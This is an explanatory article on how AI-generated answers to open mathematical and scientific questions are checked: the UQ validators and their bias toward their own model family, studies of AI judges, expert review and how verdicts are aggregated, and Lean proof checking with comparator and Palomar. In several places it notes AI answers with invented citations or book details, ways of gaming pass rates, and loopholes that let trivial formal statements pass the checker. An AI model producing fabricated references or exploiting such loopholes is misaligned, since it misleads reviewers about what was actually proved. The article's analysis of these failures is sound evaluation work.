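Nie and colleagues also tested whether results on HLE carry over to questions like UQ's. They collected 30 Stack Exchange questions that met UQ's other criteria but had known answers, and ran the same validators on them unchanged. The pattern of accuracies was similar to that on HLE. However, the sample was small, and somebody had already solved every question in it. Many of UQ's mathematical questions also call for a long proof, which is harder to judge than a number or a name.

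The model that answers the most questions correctly may not be the best at judging answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered more HLE questions correctly than o3 did, but o3 was the better validator. Nie and colleagues found the same kind of reversal between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini when they ran them in the pipeline. Anyone choosing a model to screen answers therefore has to test how well it screens them, rather than simply pick the top-ranked model.

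### Bias towards a model's own family

A validator's mistakes affect some models more than others, which makes them a bigger problem for comparing models. Nie and colleagues measured this by taking the share of each model's answers that a validator accepted and subtracting the share that were correct. With simple prompts, Gemini overrated its own answers much more than those of other models. OpenAI's models overrated each other's answers, and Claude overrated every model's. A more capable judge from the same developer showed less of this bias, but still some.

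The o3 pipeline removed most of the overrating, including the preference for other OpenAI models. Nie and colleagues conclude that better validation makes comparisons fairer as well as more accurate. That is reasonable for totals, but a total can be accurate even when many individual verdicts are wrong. In a sample with 64 correct answers, the pipeline accepted 71, so its estimate of the models' overall performance was nearly perfect. But only 22 of the accepted answers were correct. The 49 wrong answers it accepted roughly offset the 42 correct ones it rejected.

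Another of their experiments shows that this is an unreliable basis for a ranking. They used six validators of varying strength to rank the models that had answered the HLE questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, o4-mini and o3-mini each came first under at least one validator, and a model could drop several places from one validator to the next. A slightly better validator didn't reliably produce a better ranking, and only the strongest, the o3 pipeline, matched the true order.

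Researchers could use HLE's answer key to check which ranking was right, but unsolved questions have no key, so the people running a platform couldn't tell a correct ranking from five incorrect ones. This is the main reason UQ ranks models by their number of verified answers. The site also shows the validator's pass rates, which were highest for o3-pro, with 75 of 500 answers passing, and zero for GPT-4o, but Nie and colleagues describe these rates as indicative, not conclusive. A developer who targeted the pass rate could raise it by making wrong answers more convincing.

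### Judges from 2026

All the models in UQ's tests date from 2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones have since replaced them. The arithmetic still applies, but the values of r and f are out of date. Newer tests of AI judges cover different tasks, so they can't supply replacement values, but they do show whether some of the same weaknesses remain.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could judge proposals for AI safety research, another task with no answer key. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 prompts, each describing a research problem. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the proposals from 1 to 5, and four researchers were assigned to each prompt. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which a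 researcher who reported strong confidence had scored one at least two points above the other. A model being tested had to pick the proposal the researcher preferred.

The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, picked the proposal that a researcher had preferred in 60% of pairs. The other models scored from about 41% upwards, and none was clearly different from a coin toss. Baig and colleagues estimated 77% for human experts by checking how often scores from other researchers, who hadn't discussed the proposals with that researcher, matched the researcher's preference. Agreement was 83% in the 50 of 92 pairs where a single other researcher had scored both proposals. Each model's score has a margin of roughly ten points either way, so the test provides little evidence about which model is better than another.

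Two of the models' weaknesses would matter in any validator. Swapping the order of the two proposals changed the probabilities that models gave by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its prompt, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the prompt, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same prompt. On the other 74 pairs, Fable 5 reached 69% accuracy. UQ's cycle-consistency check rewards an answer for matching its question, so a judge with this bias might count that match twice, once in the check and again when judging correctness.

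Fable 5 rose from 48% at its lowest reasoning setting to 60% at its highest. Baig and colleagues had models either choose between two proposals or score one at a time, and Fable 5 was the only model that improved consistently with more reasoning in both formats. As with UQ's extra rounds, more computation did not always improve judgment.

The comparison with humans drew objections when the researchers posted *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong. One reader pointed out that the researchers had talked to each other before settling their scores and the models hadn't. Before discussion, the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, which is no better than the models. One of the study's authors accepted that it would be fairer to say models do worse than pairs of researchers who have discussed the proposals, but argued that thinking time should help a reasoning model at least as much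 as a staged conversation would. Another reader estimated that the researchers had spent about ten minutes on each proposal and that Fable 5 had used very little text and no web search, and argued that neither had done enough to form a considered opinion.

Preferring one proposal to another also differs from judging whether an answer is true. Proposals have no hidden error that decides which one is better, and two good researchers may want different things. Still, the formula shows roughly how weak 60% accuracy would be in a screening tool. A validator that was right 60% of the time about both correct and wrong answers would raise a base rate of 13% to a precision of only 18%. At 77% accuracy, precision would reach 33%, about the same as the o3 pipeline on HLE.

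*SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard closer to correctness. It reconstructs 1,099 machine-learning proposals from papers submitted to a major conference and labels them with peer reviewers' soundness scores. A model has to judge whether the method is viable before anyone runs the experiment. The standard is still human opinion, but the reviewers based it on the finished paper.

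Current AI judges also differ in how strict they are. In *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (2026), three models checked the same answers from two small models for safety problems. GPT-6.1 Sol flagged 48.8% of the answers, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash 36.8% and Claude Opus 5.5 26.2%. The researchers had predicted that every pair of judges would agree on at least 85% of the answers, but GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 agreed on only 77%.

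The gap between GPT's 48.8% and Claude's 26.2% accounts for nearly all of the 23% of answers on which the two judges differed, so GPT must have flagged almost every answer that Claude did, plus many more. The two mostly agreed about which answers were worst, but GPT applied a stricter standard. If a platform rejected every flagged answer, experts would receive 74 of every 100 answers from the same models with Claude as the judge, and 51 with GPT.

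## How experts check an answer and how their verdicts are combined

Someone who knows the subject still needs to check an answer that passes the validator. On UQ, each question's page shows the models' answers, the prompts that produced them, the validator's results and any earlier reviews. Reviewers rate the answer's correctness and their own confidence, and can also comment on the question itself, for example if it is badly worded. Developers can add reviews written by their own AI systems.

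The validator's reasoning can save a reviewer a lot of time. In one example from Nie and colleagues, o3 gave a flawed proof of a result about all bounded continuous functions on a certain kind of space. The validator flagged a step that required closely approximating any such function by functions that are zero outside a limited region, which is impossible for a function that equals 1 everywhere. A mathematician can confirm this flaw in a minute, but finding it in a page of dense mathematics takes skill.

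In UQ's small check on 25 questions, reviewers judged the reasoning sound for only 76% of the answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro, the one model whose answers sometimes passed. The figure was at least 96% for each of the other three models.

### The original asker as reviewer

UQ invites the people who posted the questions on Stack Exchange to check the answers, and Nie and colleagues thank 24 of them by name. An asker knows what they wanted, which the written question may not fully convey. One asker had asked how to estimate the temperature of a planet orbiting close to a black hole. The model o4-mini described a method but left some of the calculation undone. The asker would have liked to see one of the factors worked out. Another reviewer might have marked the answer incomplete, but the asker said they would accept it because they could now finish the calculation themselves.

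Sometimes only the asker can judge whether an answer meets the question's requirements. One asker wanted to evaluate a difficult integral by standard methods, without differential geometry, and o3-pro found the right value using multivariable calculus. A PhD candidate in mathematics, one of the UQ paper's authors, confirmed the result but couldn't tell whether the method was standard enough for the asker. The verdict was "correct (borderline)".

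*Bolzano* (2026) applies the same idea to open questions in published papers. An AI system for mathematical research made 3,800 automated attempts, and its developers sent the few hundred resulting solutions to the papers' authors. Some of those authors plan to include the results in revised versions. Four of the confirmed solutions answered questions from papers accepted at STOC 2026, a leading conference in theoretical computer science.

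An asker's approval is limited evidence that an answer is correct, though, because askers usually don't know the answer beforehand and may not be able to check a long one.

### UQ's first verdicts

By 22 September 2025, 144 of UQ's 500 questions had an answer that had passed the validator. Reviewers had checked answers to 91 of those questions and accepted an answer to 10. Six of the ten were in mathematics, with one each in physics, statistics, programming and retrocomputing. Four answers to questions in the "diamond" subset had passed the validator, and the three that reviewers checked were all wrong.

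The accepted statistics answer shows that a verdict of "correct" can leave details unchecked. The question starts with a tall matrix of random numbers whose rows are stretched by fixed factors. A standard procedure, QR decomposition, then turns its columns into perpendicular columns of length 1, and the asker wanted the probability distribution of the result. DeepSeek-R1 named a known distribution, gave a formula for it and sketched a derivation. The asker replied that the solution looked correct at first sight and that they would go through the details later. The PhD candidate thought the approach was sound but said there might be minor errors, which they left to a specialist. UQ recorded the answer as correct, and it is the only DeepSeek-R1 answer counted as verified.

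DeepSeek-R1's formula is right for a matrix with one column, but wrong for two or more unless the stretching factors are equal. QR decomposition keeps the direction of the first column, which tends to lie close to the directions that were stretched most. The second column must be perpendicular to the first, so it tends to point away from those directions. The two columns therefore behave differently, but the formula gives the same probability if they swap places. The distribution DeepSeek-R1 named belongs to a related procedure that treats all the columns alike.

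Reviewers can also reject an answer that is mostly right. A user of Stack Exchange's Science Fiction & Fantasy site was looking for a 1970s story in which a man wakes to find that society has collapsed, rescues a child and learns that the enemy "look just like you". The model o3-pro identified it as Wilson Tucker's novel *The Year of the Quiet Sun* and matched the plot to the asker's memories point by point. The UQ team posted this answer on the site, where a user noticed that the details it gave about the book's length and publication history were mostly invented, and asked how far the rest could be trusted. The site, which doesn't allow AI-generated text, deleted the post. Someone then posted an answer that named the same book and cited the model's answer, and the asker accepted it. UQ's verdict on o3-pro's answer is "incorrect".

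### Why early verdicts lean towards rejection

A reviewer can reject a proof after finding one false step, but to accept it they have to check every step, and often the cited papers too. One MathOverflow question asked for a construction linking two branches of logic, and o3-pro answered with several pages of advanced mathematics. The reviewer looked up one of the references in the journal's table of contents, found that it didn't exist and marked the answer incorrect. The reviewer didn't mention the mathematics in the published verdict, and confirming the answer might have taken a specialist days.

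Nie and colleagues acknowledge that their results are biased because reviewers finish with wrong answers sooner. For example, if 100 answers pass the validator and 30 are right, reviewers might spend the first few months refuting 50 of the 70 wrong answers, mostly because of false citations and obvious gaps, and confirming 6 of the 30 right ones. They would have accepted 11% of the 56 answers they had settled, although 30% of the 100 were right. UQ's actual acceptance rate was also 11%, or 10 questions out of 91.

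The bias shrinks if reviewers eventually get to the difficult answers, but they may not. For example, UQ lists a Gemini 2.5 Pro answer from 1 August 2025, about groups acting on vector spaces, as "Needs Human Verification". The bias also varies by subject. It is worst for long proofs and smaller when answers are easy to check. An asker can recognise a half-remembered novel from a good summary, and the answer to some mathematical questions is an object that anyone can test.

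### Several meanings of "correct"

Reviewers use UQ's form to judge whether an answer is correct, but an answer to an open problem can be correct and still not solve it. The clearest evidence comes from a study of Aletheia, a Google DeepMind research agent that writes proofs and checks them in ordinary mathematical language. In December 2025, Feng, Trinh and colleagues ran it on the 700 problems then marked "open" on Thomas Bloom's site (*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, 2026).

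Aletheia's own checking reduced the 700 responses to 212 that might be correct. A team of mathematicians, most of them not specialists in the relevant areas, then read those quickly, accepting some mistakes to narrow them to 27. Specialists examined the 27 carefully and consulted outside experts when they weren't sure whether a correct solution was new. Of the 212 responses, 12 were too ambiguous to grade, often because the question itself was open-ended. The other 200 divide as follows.

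| Verdict | Answers |
|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Correct, but for a misread or badly stated problem | 50 |
| Correct, but a solution was already in the literature | 8 |
| Correct and apparently new | 5 |

Feng and colleagues call the 63 answers in the last three groups "technically correct" and the 13 in the last two "meaningfully correct". The success rate is 31.5% of the graded answers if all valid arguments count, 6.5% if only those that addressed the intended problem count, and 2.5% if only new solutions count.

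None of these figures is the share of open problems that Aletheia can solve. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against reading 13 out of 700 that way, because the 13 include solutions that Aletheia found in the literature, and nobody had checked that all 700 were open.

Most of the 50 answers to the wrong problem came from ambiguous terms. Bloom's site explains its conventions, but Aletheia wasn't given them, and it often chose another legitimate meaning that made the problem trivial. In other cases, the site or Erdős himself had misstated the problem. Problem 75 asks for an infinite graph, a network of points and lines, that needs uncountably many colours if no two linked points may match. Aletheia solved it as written. The site had copied the problem accurately from a 1995 paper by Erdős, but outside experts pointed out that he had left out a condition, included in his other papers,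 on how many points the graph may have.

Checking whether a solution was new took longer than checking whether it was right. Of the eight known solutions, Aletheia had cited five from the literature. It had apparently worked out the other three without copying, and Feng and colleagues found the earlier solutions afterwards. They read Aletheia's reasoning to rule out direct copying, but they couldn't rule out that it had absorbed a solution in training, which they call "subconscious plagiarism". One of the three, Problem 397, was a variant of a question from a 2012 Chinese olympiad selection test.

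The number of new solutions fell from nine before the final literature search to five when Feng and colleagues published their first version. Later accounts give four. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) credits Aletheia with four autonomous solutions, and *Agent Solves Stubborn Math Problems* reports that nine of the 13 problems had been solved before. None of these revisions meant that a proof was wrong. Three of the original five solutions answered only part of a problem. The team's experts thought that none of the five would merit a research paper on its own, and some were at the level of a graduate exercise.

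Reviewers also have to decide how to treat mistakes that can be repaired. For Problem 652, Aletheia cited a theorem from a 1992 paper that the DeepMind team couldn't find. A 1998 paper by the same two mathematicians contains a similar theorem with different exponents. The argument still worked when the team put in the correct version, so they counted the problem as solved. UQ's reviewer had rejected the MathOverflow answer for the same kind of fault. Both decisions are defensible, because the DeepMind team wanted to know whether Aletheia had found the solution, while someone using UQ may want an answer they can rely on as it stands. But a model would score differently under the two policies.

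Repairing a proof can weaken its result. Another DeepMind model's proof of a stronger version of Problem 75 contained an invalid step. The team fixed it by assuming the continuum hypothesis, a statement about the sizes of infinite sets that can be neither proved nor disproved from the usual axioms of mathematics. The repaired proof is valid, but its result is weaker than the original claim. If reviewers can only choose between "correct" and "incorrect", two who agree completely about such a proof may still vote differently.

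### Combining several verdicts

When reviewers disagree, the simplest rule is to follow the majority. Google DeepMind's result for First Proof's first batch is based on this rule. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* reports that a majority of assessors accepted Aletheia's solutions to six of the problems. Majority voting treats all reviewers as equally reliable and does not account for how rare correct answers are.

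To see why the second point matters, suppose that 10% of the answers reaching reviewers are right, so the odds that an answer is right start at 1 to 9. Suppose also that each reviewer accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, and that reviewers' mistakes are independent. A reviewer is then 4.5 times as likely to accept a right answer as a wrong one (90% divided by 20%), so each acceptance multiplies the odds that the answer is right by 4.5.

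- After one acceptance they are 4.5 to 9, a probability of 33%.
- After two they are 20.25 to 9, or 69%.
- After three they are about 91 to 9, or 91%.

A right answer has a 10% chance of being rejected and a wrong one has an 80% chance, so a rejection divides the odds that the answer is right by 8. If two reviewers accept an answer and a third rejects it, the rejection lowers the probability that it is right from 69% to 22%, but a majority vote would still accept it.

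Out of 1,000 such answers, a majority of three reviewers would accept about 97 of the 100 right ones and 94 of the 900 wrong ones, so only about half of the accepted answers would be right. Requiring all three to agree would leave about 73 right answers and 7 wrong ones, which improves precision but loses some right answers.

UQ's confidence ratings also make it possible to give more weight to confident reviewers. Suppose that reviewers who call themselves confident accept 95% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, while hesitant reviewers accept 60% and 40%. One confident acceptance raises the probability that an answer is right from 10% to 68%, while one hesitant acceptance raises it only to 14%. It would take about seven hesitant acceptances to match a confident one. This works only if confident reviewers are right more often. Some people are confident about everything, and a careful specialist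 who has found no error in a long proof may give a low confidence rating.

### The Dawid–Skene model

A platform could judge reviewers by their record instead of their confidence, but open problems have no answer key to check that record against. In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a model that gets around this by estimating each reviewer's error rates and the correct verdicts together, using only the reviews. *Fast Dawid-Skene* (2018) notes that many researchers still use it as the baseline for newer methods.

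Each reviewer who accepts or rejects answers has two unknown rates, one for accepting right answers and one for accepting wrong ones. Separate rates are useful because a lenient reviewer and a harsh one make opposite mistakes. *Error Rate Bounds in Crowdsourcing Models* (2013) analyses a simpler model that gives each reviewer a single accuracy, which leads to a weighted majority vote.

The calculation goes round in a loop. *DAiSEE* (2016), a collection of video clips that several people labelled for boredom, confusion and other states, sets it out in four steps. Applied to a verification platform, they are:

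1. Use the reviews to make a first estimate of which answers are right, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat those estimates as true and work out each reviewer's error rates.
3. Use the error rates to estimate again which answers are right.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the figures settle.

The third step uses the same reasoning as the example above. As before, π is the base rate. For a given answer, let A be the probability of getting exactly the verdicts it received if it is right, and B the probability of getting them if it is wrong. Each is found by multiplying the individual reviewers' probabilities together. The probability p that the answer is right is

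p = πA / (πA + (1 − π)B)

The model then re-estimates π as the average of p over all the answers. To update a reviewer's rates, it counts each answer as partly right and partly wrong, in proportion to p and 1 − p. Suppose a reviewer checked four answers whose current probabilities are 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and accepted the first and third. The four count as 1.9 right answers, of which the reviewer accepted 0.9 + 0.1 = 1, or 53%. They also count as 2.1 wrong answers, of which the reviewer accepted 0.1 + 0.9 = 1, or 48%. The reviewer accepts right and wrong answers at nearly the same rate, so the model will give their verdicts almost no weight in the next round.

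*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), a guide to combining labels from several AI models, recommends Dawid–Skene when the labellers make different kinds of mistakes, since it then does better than majority voting. The guide also describes an extension called GLAD, which takes account of how hard each item is. In GLAD, the probability that a reviewer gives the right verdict is

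1 / (1 + e^(−αβ))

where α is the reviewer's ability and β is how easy the item is. A reviewer with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time on an item with β = 1, but only 55% of the time when β = 0.1. A strong record on routine answers therefore says little about someone's verdict on a proof that hardly anyone can follow.

These methods need many overlapping reviews. If each answer has only one reviewer, a harsh reviewer looks the same in the data as one who happened to get bad answers. UQ's reviewers had accepted answers to only ten questions, far too few to estimate how often each reviewer accepts a correct answer.

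### When reviewers make the same mistake

Dawid–Skene multiplies the reviewers' probabilities together, which is valid only if their mistakes are independent. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) defines this to mean that one person's response gives no information about another's once the true label is fixed. The assumption often fails for difficult answers, because if one specialist misses a subtle gap, the next is likely to miss it too.

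The earlier example can be changed to allow for this. Each reviewer still accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, but now a tenth of the wrong answers contain a flaw so well hidden that every reviewer accepts them. Each reviewer independently accepts one in nine of the other wrong answers, which keeps the overall acceptance rate for wrong answers at 20%.

| Acceptances, with no rejections | Probability right if mistakes are independent | Probability right if some flaws fool everyone |
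|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 69% | 45% |
| 3 | 91% | 44% |

The second acceptance helps much less than before, and the third slightly lowers the probability that the answer is right. By then, nearly all the remaining wrong answers are deceptive ones, which another reviewer of the same kind won't catch. That reviewer might still reject a right answer by mistake, so a right answer is slightly less likely than a deceptive one to be accepted again.

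Nobody could detect this from the individual reviewers' rates, which are the same in both versions. The Dawid–Skene model can make the problem worse. If most reviewers miss the same kind of flaw and one specialist regularly spots it, the model will rate the specialist as unreliable.

Some features of open platforms make shared mistakes more likely. A reviewer on UQ can read earlier reviews and the validator's argument before forming an opinion, and two reviewers may ask the same AI model for help. Reviewers looking for an earlier solution may all use the same search terms and miss the same old paper. A platform could hide earlier verdicts until a reviewer has submitted their own, although this would mean some repeated work. It could also have one reviewer check the references and another check the argument, since a second reviewer who looks for a different kind of error helps more than a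 third who repeats the first one's reading.

### Disagreements and reopened verdicts

Experts often disagree before they talk to each other, as the researchers did in Baig and colleagues' test of AI safety proposals. Judging a proof depends less on taste, but reviewers still need to agree on what counts as an answer.

UQ's reviewers rejected two answers that called a question open but accepted a third. The model o3 answered a question about the speed of a common method for solving logic problems with "Nobody knows", and explained why neither a proof nor a counterexample was available. A reviewer marked it incorrect because it didn't settle the question. Another reviewer rejected o4-mini's answer about the eigenvalues of a graph as "a long winded way of saying 'I don't know.'" UQ accepted o3-pro's similar reply about whether a collection of numbers keeps growing forever, though that reply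 also proved that the collection grows at each of the first two steps. UQ's validator passed all three answers, even though it had been instructed to reject any answer that merely calls the problem open.

Publishing the reasons for a verdict makes such differences visible. First Proof released its referees' reports, so readers can see whether a referee rejected a solution for a false step or for a missing explanation. On Bloom's site, people argue about solutions in public, and *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) recounts one discussion that covered nearly every kind of verdict. The problem's wording was vague, so people first had to work out what Erdős had meant. An AI system then produced a second proof, and some readers thought the proof relied on a human's observation, which would have meant the AI hadn't solved the problem on its own. This was a misunderstanding, and Terence Tao's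 support helped settle it. A user called KoishiChan, who had often found earlier solutions to problems credited to AI, searched for one here and found nothing.

The outcome was that AI had solved the problem on its own and that no earlier solution was known. But Kevin Barreto, who helped produce the result, stresses in Feng and colleagues' paper that the argument closely follows earlier human ones and seems to draw on work by the mathematician Carl Pomerance.

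Verdicts that nobody disputes can also be wrong, so some maintainers recheck them. *OpenFrontiers* (2026) describes a collection of open problems, along with a set of solved ones that models try to solve again. Its compilers reviewed an earlier version and removed two problems from the Kourovka Notebook. The answer to one was already in the literature. A preprint had proposed a solution to the other using a specially constructed group, but the compilers found that the group had a symmetry that undermined the solution. They also moved four problems from the open list to the solved one because people or AI systems had resolved them during 2026.

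## What proof checkers take over from reviewers and what they leave

If somebody formalizes a proof, usually in Lean, a computer can check each step, a job that takes reviewers a long time. Reviewers then don't need to read the steps, but they still have to judge whether the proof answers the question, whether it is new, who deserves credit and what anyone can learn from it.

### How Lean checks a proof

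*Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) follows the mathematician David Hilbert in defining a proof as a list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. Mathematicians don't write papers this way. In Lean, they write something closer to a computer program, and software fills in the small steps.

A Lean file contains a statement and a proof. For the theorem that the square root of 2 is irrational, the statement might be that no rational number q satisfies q × q = 2, and the proof might start by naming the numerator and denominator of q. Authors can use definitions and theorems from Mathlib, a large shared library, instead of starting from the axioms. They can also write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, and Lean reports the gap.

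A small program, the kernel, then checks the whole proof against Lean's logical rules. It doesn't matter who wrote the proof or how persuasive it sounds. A bug in the software that filled in the steps shouldn't matter either, because the kernel checks that software's output. In *AI is turning math into a science*, Cutts (2026) describes the kernel as relatively simple and readable by people. She says it is good practice to run a proof through more than one kernel, in case it exploits a quirk in one of them.

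The proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows how much reading a proof checker can save. Levent Alpöge posted a four-page summary and 17 million lines of Lean code. Claude's draft in ordinary prose ran to 250,000 pages, and he thought it would be wrong to impose it on other mathematicians. Cutts calculates that just reading the code would take more than 13 working years. Independent mathematicians and Lean's developers have nevertheless verified the proof.

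The software around the kernel can still mislead people. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, September 2026) includes a screenshot in which Lean put check marks beside a tiny, nonsensical proof of the theorem. The bug was in a function that cuts up text strings, not in the kernel's logic, and a later version of Lean fixed it.

### How far automatic formalization has come

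Formalizing a major proof used to take years. Lee (2026) notes in *(auto)formalization, but why* that formalizing Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says how densely spheres can be packed, took ten years and more than 20 people. Asher (2026) reports in *Formalize everything, now!* that Kevin Buzzard received a five-year grant of about £934,000 to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, but aimed only to reduce it to results known in the 1980s. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had formalized the theorem in 11 days.

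Individual mathematicians can now do this too. In *Autoformalization is now very easy*, Armstrong (2026) lists seven results and papers that he and his collaborators formalized within about three weeks. One was a 145-page paper of his own, which took about 36 hours and 270,000 lines of Lean. He recommends a $200-a-month subscription to Claude or ChatGPT, and ideally both. One AI agent directs up to 12 others working at once. A cheap model writes much of the code and gets about 80% of it right, and stronger models repair the rest. The agents write the most important statements first and freeze them so that no agent can change them later.

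Some proofs are still much harder to formalize than others. *AutoformBench* (Cabannes, 2026) tested whether models could translate informal proofs of 341 theorems from 24 advanced sources into Lean. For each theorem, the models were given a formal statement that mathematicians had written and audited. Success depended less on the branch of mathematics than on whether a model could build the definitions and smaller theorems that Lean's libraries lacked. A correct answer in an area that the libraries barely cover may therefore come without a formal proof.

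### When the formal statement isn't the question

The kernel confirms that a proof proves the formal statement. It can't confirm that the formal statement means what the question meant.

Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, demonstrated this with Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number n greater than 2 is the sum of two primes p and q. Karazoupis deliberately replaced the requirement p + q = n with a condition that amounts to (p + q) − n = 0. The two look equivalent but differ in Lean, where subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives zero. For example, 6 − 20 = 0, so the primes 3 and 3 satisfy the condition for every even number from 6 upwards. Karazoupis checked 999,998 even numbers, and 3 + 3 was the wrong sum for every one except 6. All six kernel checks correctly accepted the proof,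 because it is a valid proof of a trivial statement.

Accidental errors can be just as small. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) uses the example of the theorem that a continuous function on a compact set reaches a maximum. If the formal version leaves out the condition that the set isn't empty, it is false. In the correct version, there is some point x where the function's value is at least as high as at every point y. If the order is reversed, so that for every y there is some x with a value at least as high, the statement is trivial because x can be y itself.

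Estimates of how often formalization changes a statement's meaning vary widely. In a pilot study for *The Faithfulness Gap*, 19% of an AI system's formalizations in graduate-level analysis changed the meaning. *Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit in which only about 43% of proved statements were faithful. The human auditors for *M2F* (2026), a system that formalizes whole textbooks, found nothing to correct in the statements they checked. The rate evidently depends on the system and the material, so a platform can't assume that its own is low.

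Added assumptions can also make a theorem worthless. Anything follows from contradictory assumptions, so a theorem about a number that is both even and odd is true whatever it concludes. An author can declare the hard part of a proof to be an axiom. Rute (2025) said in the Lean community's chat that every extra axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust. A surprisingly easy proof is a warning sign. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) encourages its AI auditor to look for simple proofs or disproofs, because a theorem from a leading journal shouldn't have one.

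Google DeepMind's results on the Erdős problems suggest how much work proof checkers would leave to reviewers. Suppose Aletheia had formalized each of its 200 graded answers using its own reading of the problem. Lean would have eliminated the 137 flawed ones, but the 50 that solved a misread or badly stated problem could still have passed. The specialists would have compared 63 statements with the original problems instead of reading 200 proofs, and would have rejected most of the 63.

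*Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) examined OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time. It found that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written one. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, seven specialists in formalization (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) think there is little doubt that the result is correct, although they call the written proof mostly incomprehensible. Both papers can be right, because a Lean proof can establish a theorem even when the accompanying paper contains mistakes. Reviewers therefore need to give separate verdicts on the theorem and the paper.

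Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any computational problem. This rules out a program that always translates such prose correctly, but most questions are far less ambiguous than the worst case. LeanTrail, a tool described in *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026), searches a formal proof for gaps without using AI, then has a language model compare the Lean statement with the paper's. The model may misjudge whether the two statements match, but it can't make an unproved result count as proved.

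### Comparator files and Palomar

A platform can fix the formal statement in advance so that solvers can't change the question. A program called comparator does this with two files. Whoever sets the problem writes a challenge file, which contains the theorem with "sorry" in place of the proof. The solver submits a solution file with the same theorem and a full proof. Comparator checks that the statement and every definition it uses are the same in both files, that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and that the kernel accepts the proof. It compiles the solution in a sandbox, isolated from the rest of the computer, in case the file is malicious.

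The challenge still has to state the problem correctly. Karazoupis's version of Goldbach's conjecture passed comparator because the statement being checked was faulty. A challenge file for Problem 75 copied faithfully from Erdős's 1995 paper would also be wrong, because he left out a condition there.

Some challenges also leave a definition for the solver to fill in, which creates another loophole. The documentation for Lean's *Comparator* gives the example of a challenge that asks whether the Riemann hypothesis is true or false. A solver could define the answer as "the Riemann hypothesis" and prove that the hypothesis is equivalent to itself. Comparator would accept this, so the documentation says someone or something else must always check such solutions.

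In December 2025, Rute didn't know whether anybody used comparator. It now comes with Lean. Palomar, a public registry of Lean-verified mathematics that opened in August 2026, runs it on every submission. Terence Tao, who sits on the registry's scientific advisory board, explained the need for it in *Palomar*, a post on his blog What's new. Readers who aren't Lean experts find it hard to tell whether a project proves what its authors say. They have to check that the proofs compile and contain no cheats such as extra axioms, and that the formal statements match the informal ones.

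Comparator handles the first two checks, and Palomar's rules make the third manageable. Under Palomar's submission template, a challenge file can't exceed 1,000 lines, however long the proof is, and can take definitions only from Lean itself and three approved libraries. Submitters must say whether they are formalizing a published result, adapting it, proving it independently or presenting a new one. They also record the authors, the use of automation and any review. According to the template, a pass doesn't establish that a result is mathematically significant, faithful to a source, new or peer reviewed.

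Someone still has to search the literature and decide who deserves credit. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) notes that mathematicians have begun to use Lean as a time-stamp, to claim a theorem before they write it up. The date can show who finished a proof first, but not whose ideas it used. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result angered mathematicians partly because of how OpenAI credited earlier ideas, and the Lean proof couldn't settle that dispute.

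### Prove2Me: auditing the statements and leaving the proofs to agents

Prove2Me, which Chen and colleagues described in August 2026, is an open platform where people and their AI agents formalize mathematics together. A user, called the captain, launches a "mission", such as formalizing the main theorem of a paper. The mission consists of a goal, the definitions it needs and the main intermediate results. The captain's AI agent can draft these in Lean, but the captain must confirm each statement individually, and a moderator reviews the mission before it opens. Nobody can edit the statements after publication.

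Captains don't have to read Lean. A second AI agent translates the Lean code back into ordinary mathematics without seeing the original, and the captain compares the two versions. This lets many more people audit, but the weak point is the translator, which could miss the same subtlety as the agent that wrote the code. *M2F* therefore uses AI reviewers only to sort statements and relies on people for the final check.

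Anyone can then set an AI agent to work on the mission. An agent may prove the goal by assuming smaller, unproved theorems. Each becomes a separate task, and once agents have proved them all, the platform marks the goal as proved. Nobody has to audit the smaller theorems, because agents can't prove a false one. A false theorem can waste effort, but it can't make a false goal pass. In one mission, an agent proposed a theorem that a second agent disproved. The first agent added a missing condition, and the corrected version helped complete the proof. Disproofs catch false statements, but they wouldn't catch one that is true but too weak, like Karazoupis's version of Goldbach's conjecture. If the goal itself is too weak, the captain has to notice.

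Chen and colleagues report on missions that contributors completed between mid-June and the end of July 2026. They also include, for context, a textbook that another group had formalized with a large, centrally run swarm of agents.

| Project | Lines of Lean | Agents | Days | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact matrix completion (paper) | 81,000 | 9 | 16 | $600 |
| Sipser–Gács–Lautemann theorem | 55,000 | 3 | 8 | $400 |
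| *Bandit Algorithms* (textbook) | 151,000 | 6 | 13 | $400 |
| *Introduction to Linear Optimization* (textbook) | 17,000 | 4 | 7 | $200 |
| Algebraic combinatorics textbook (central swarm) | 130,000 | 30,000 | 7 | $100,000 |

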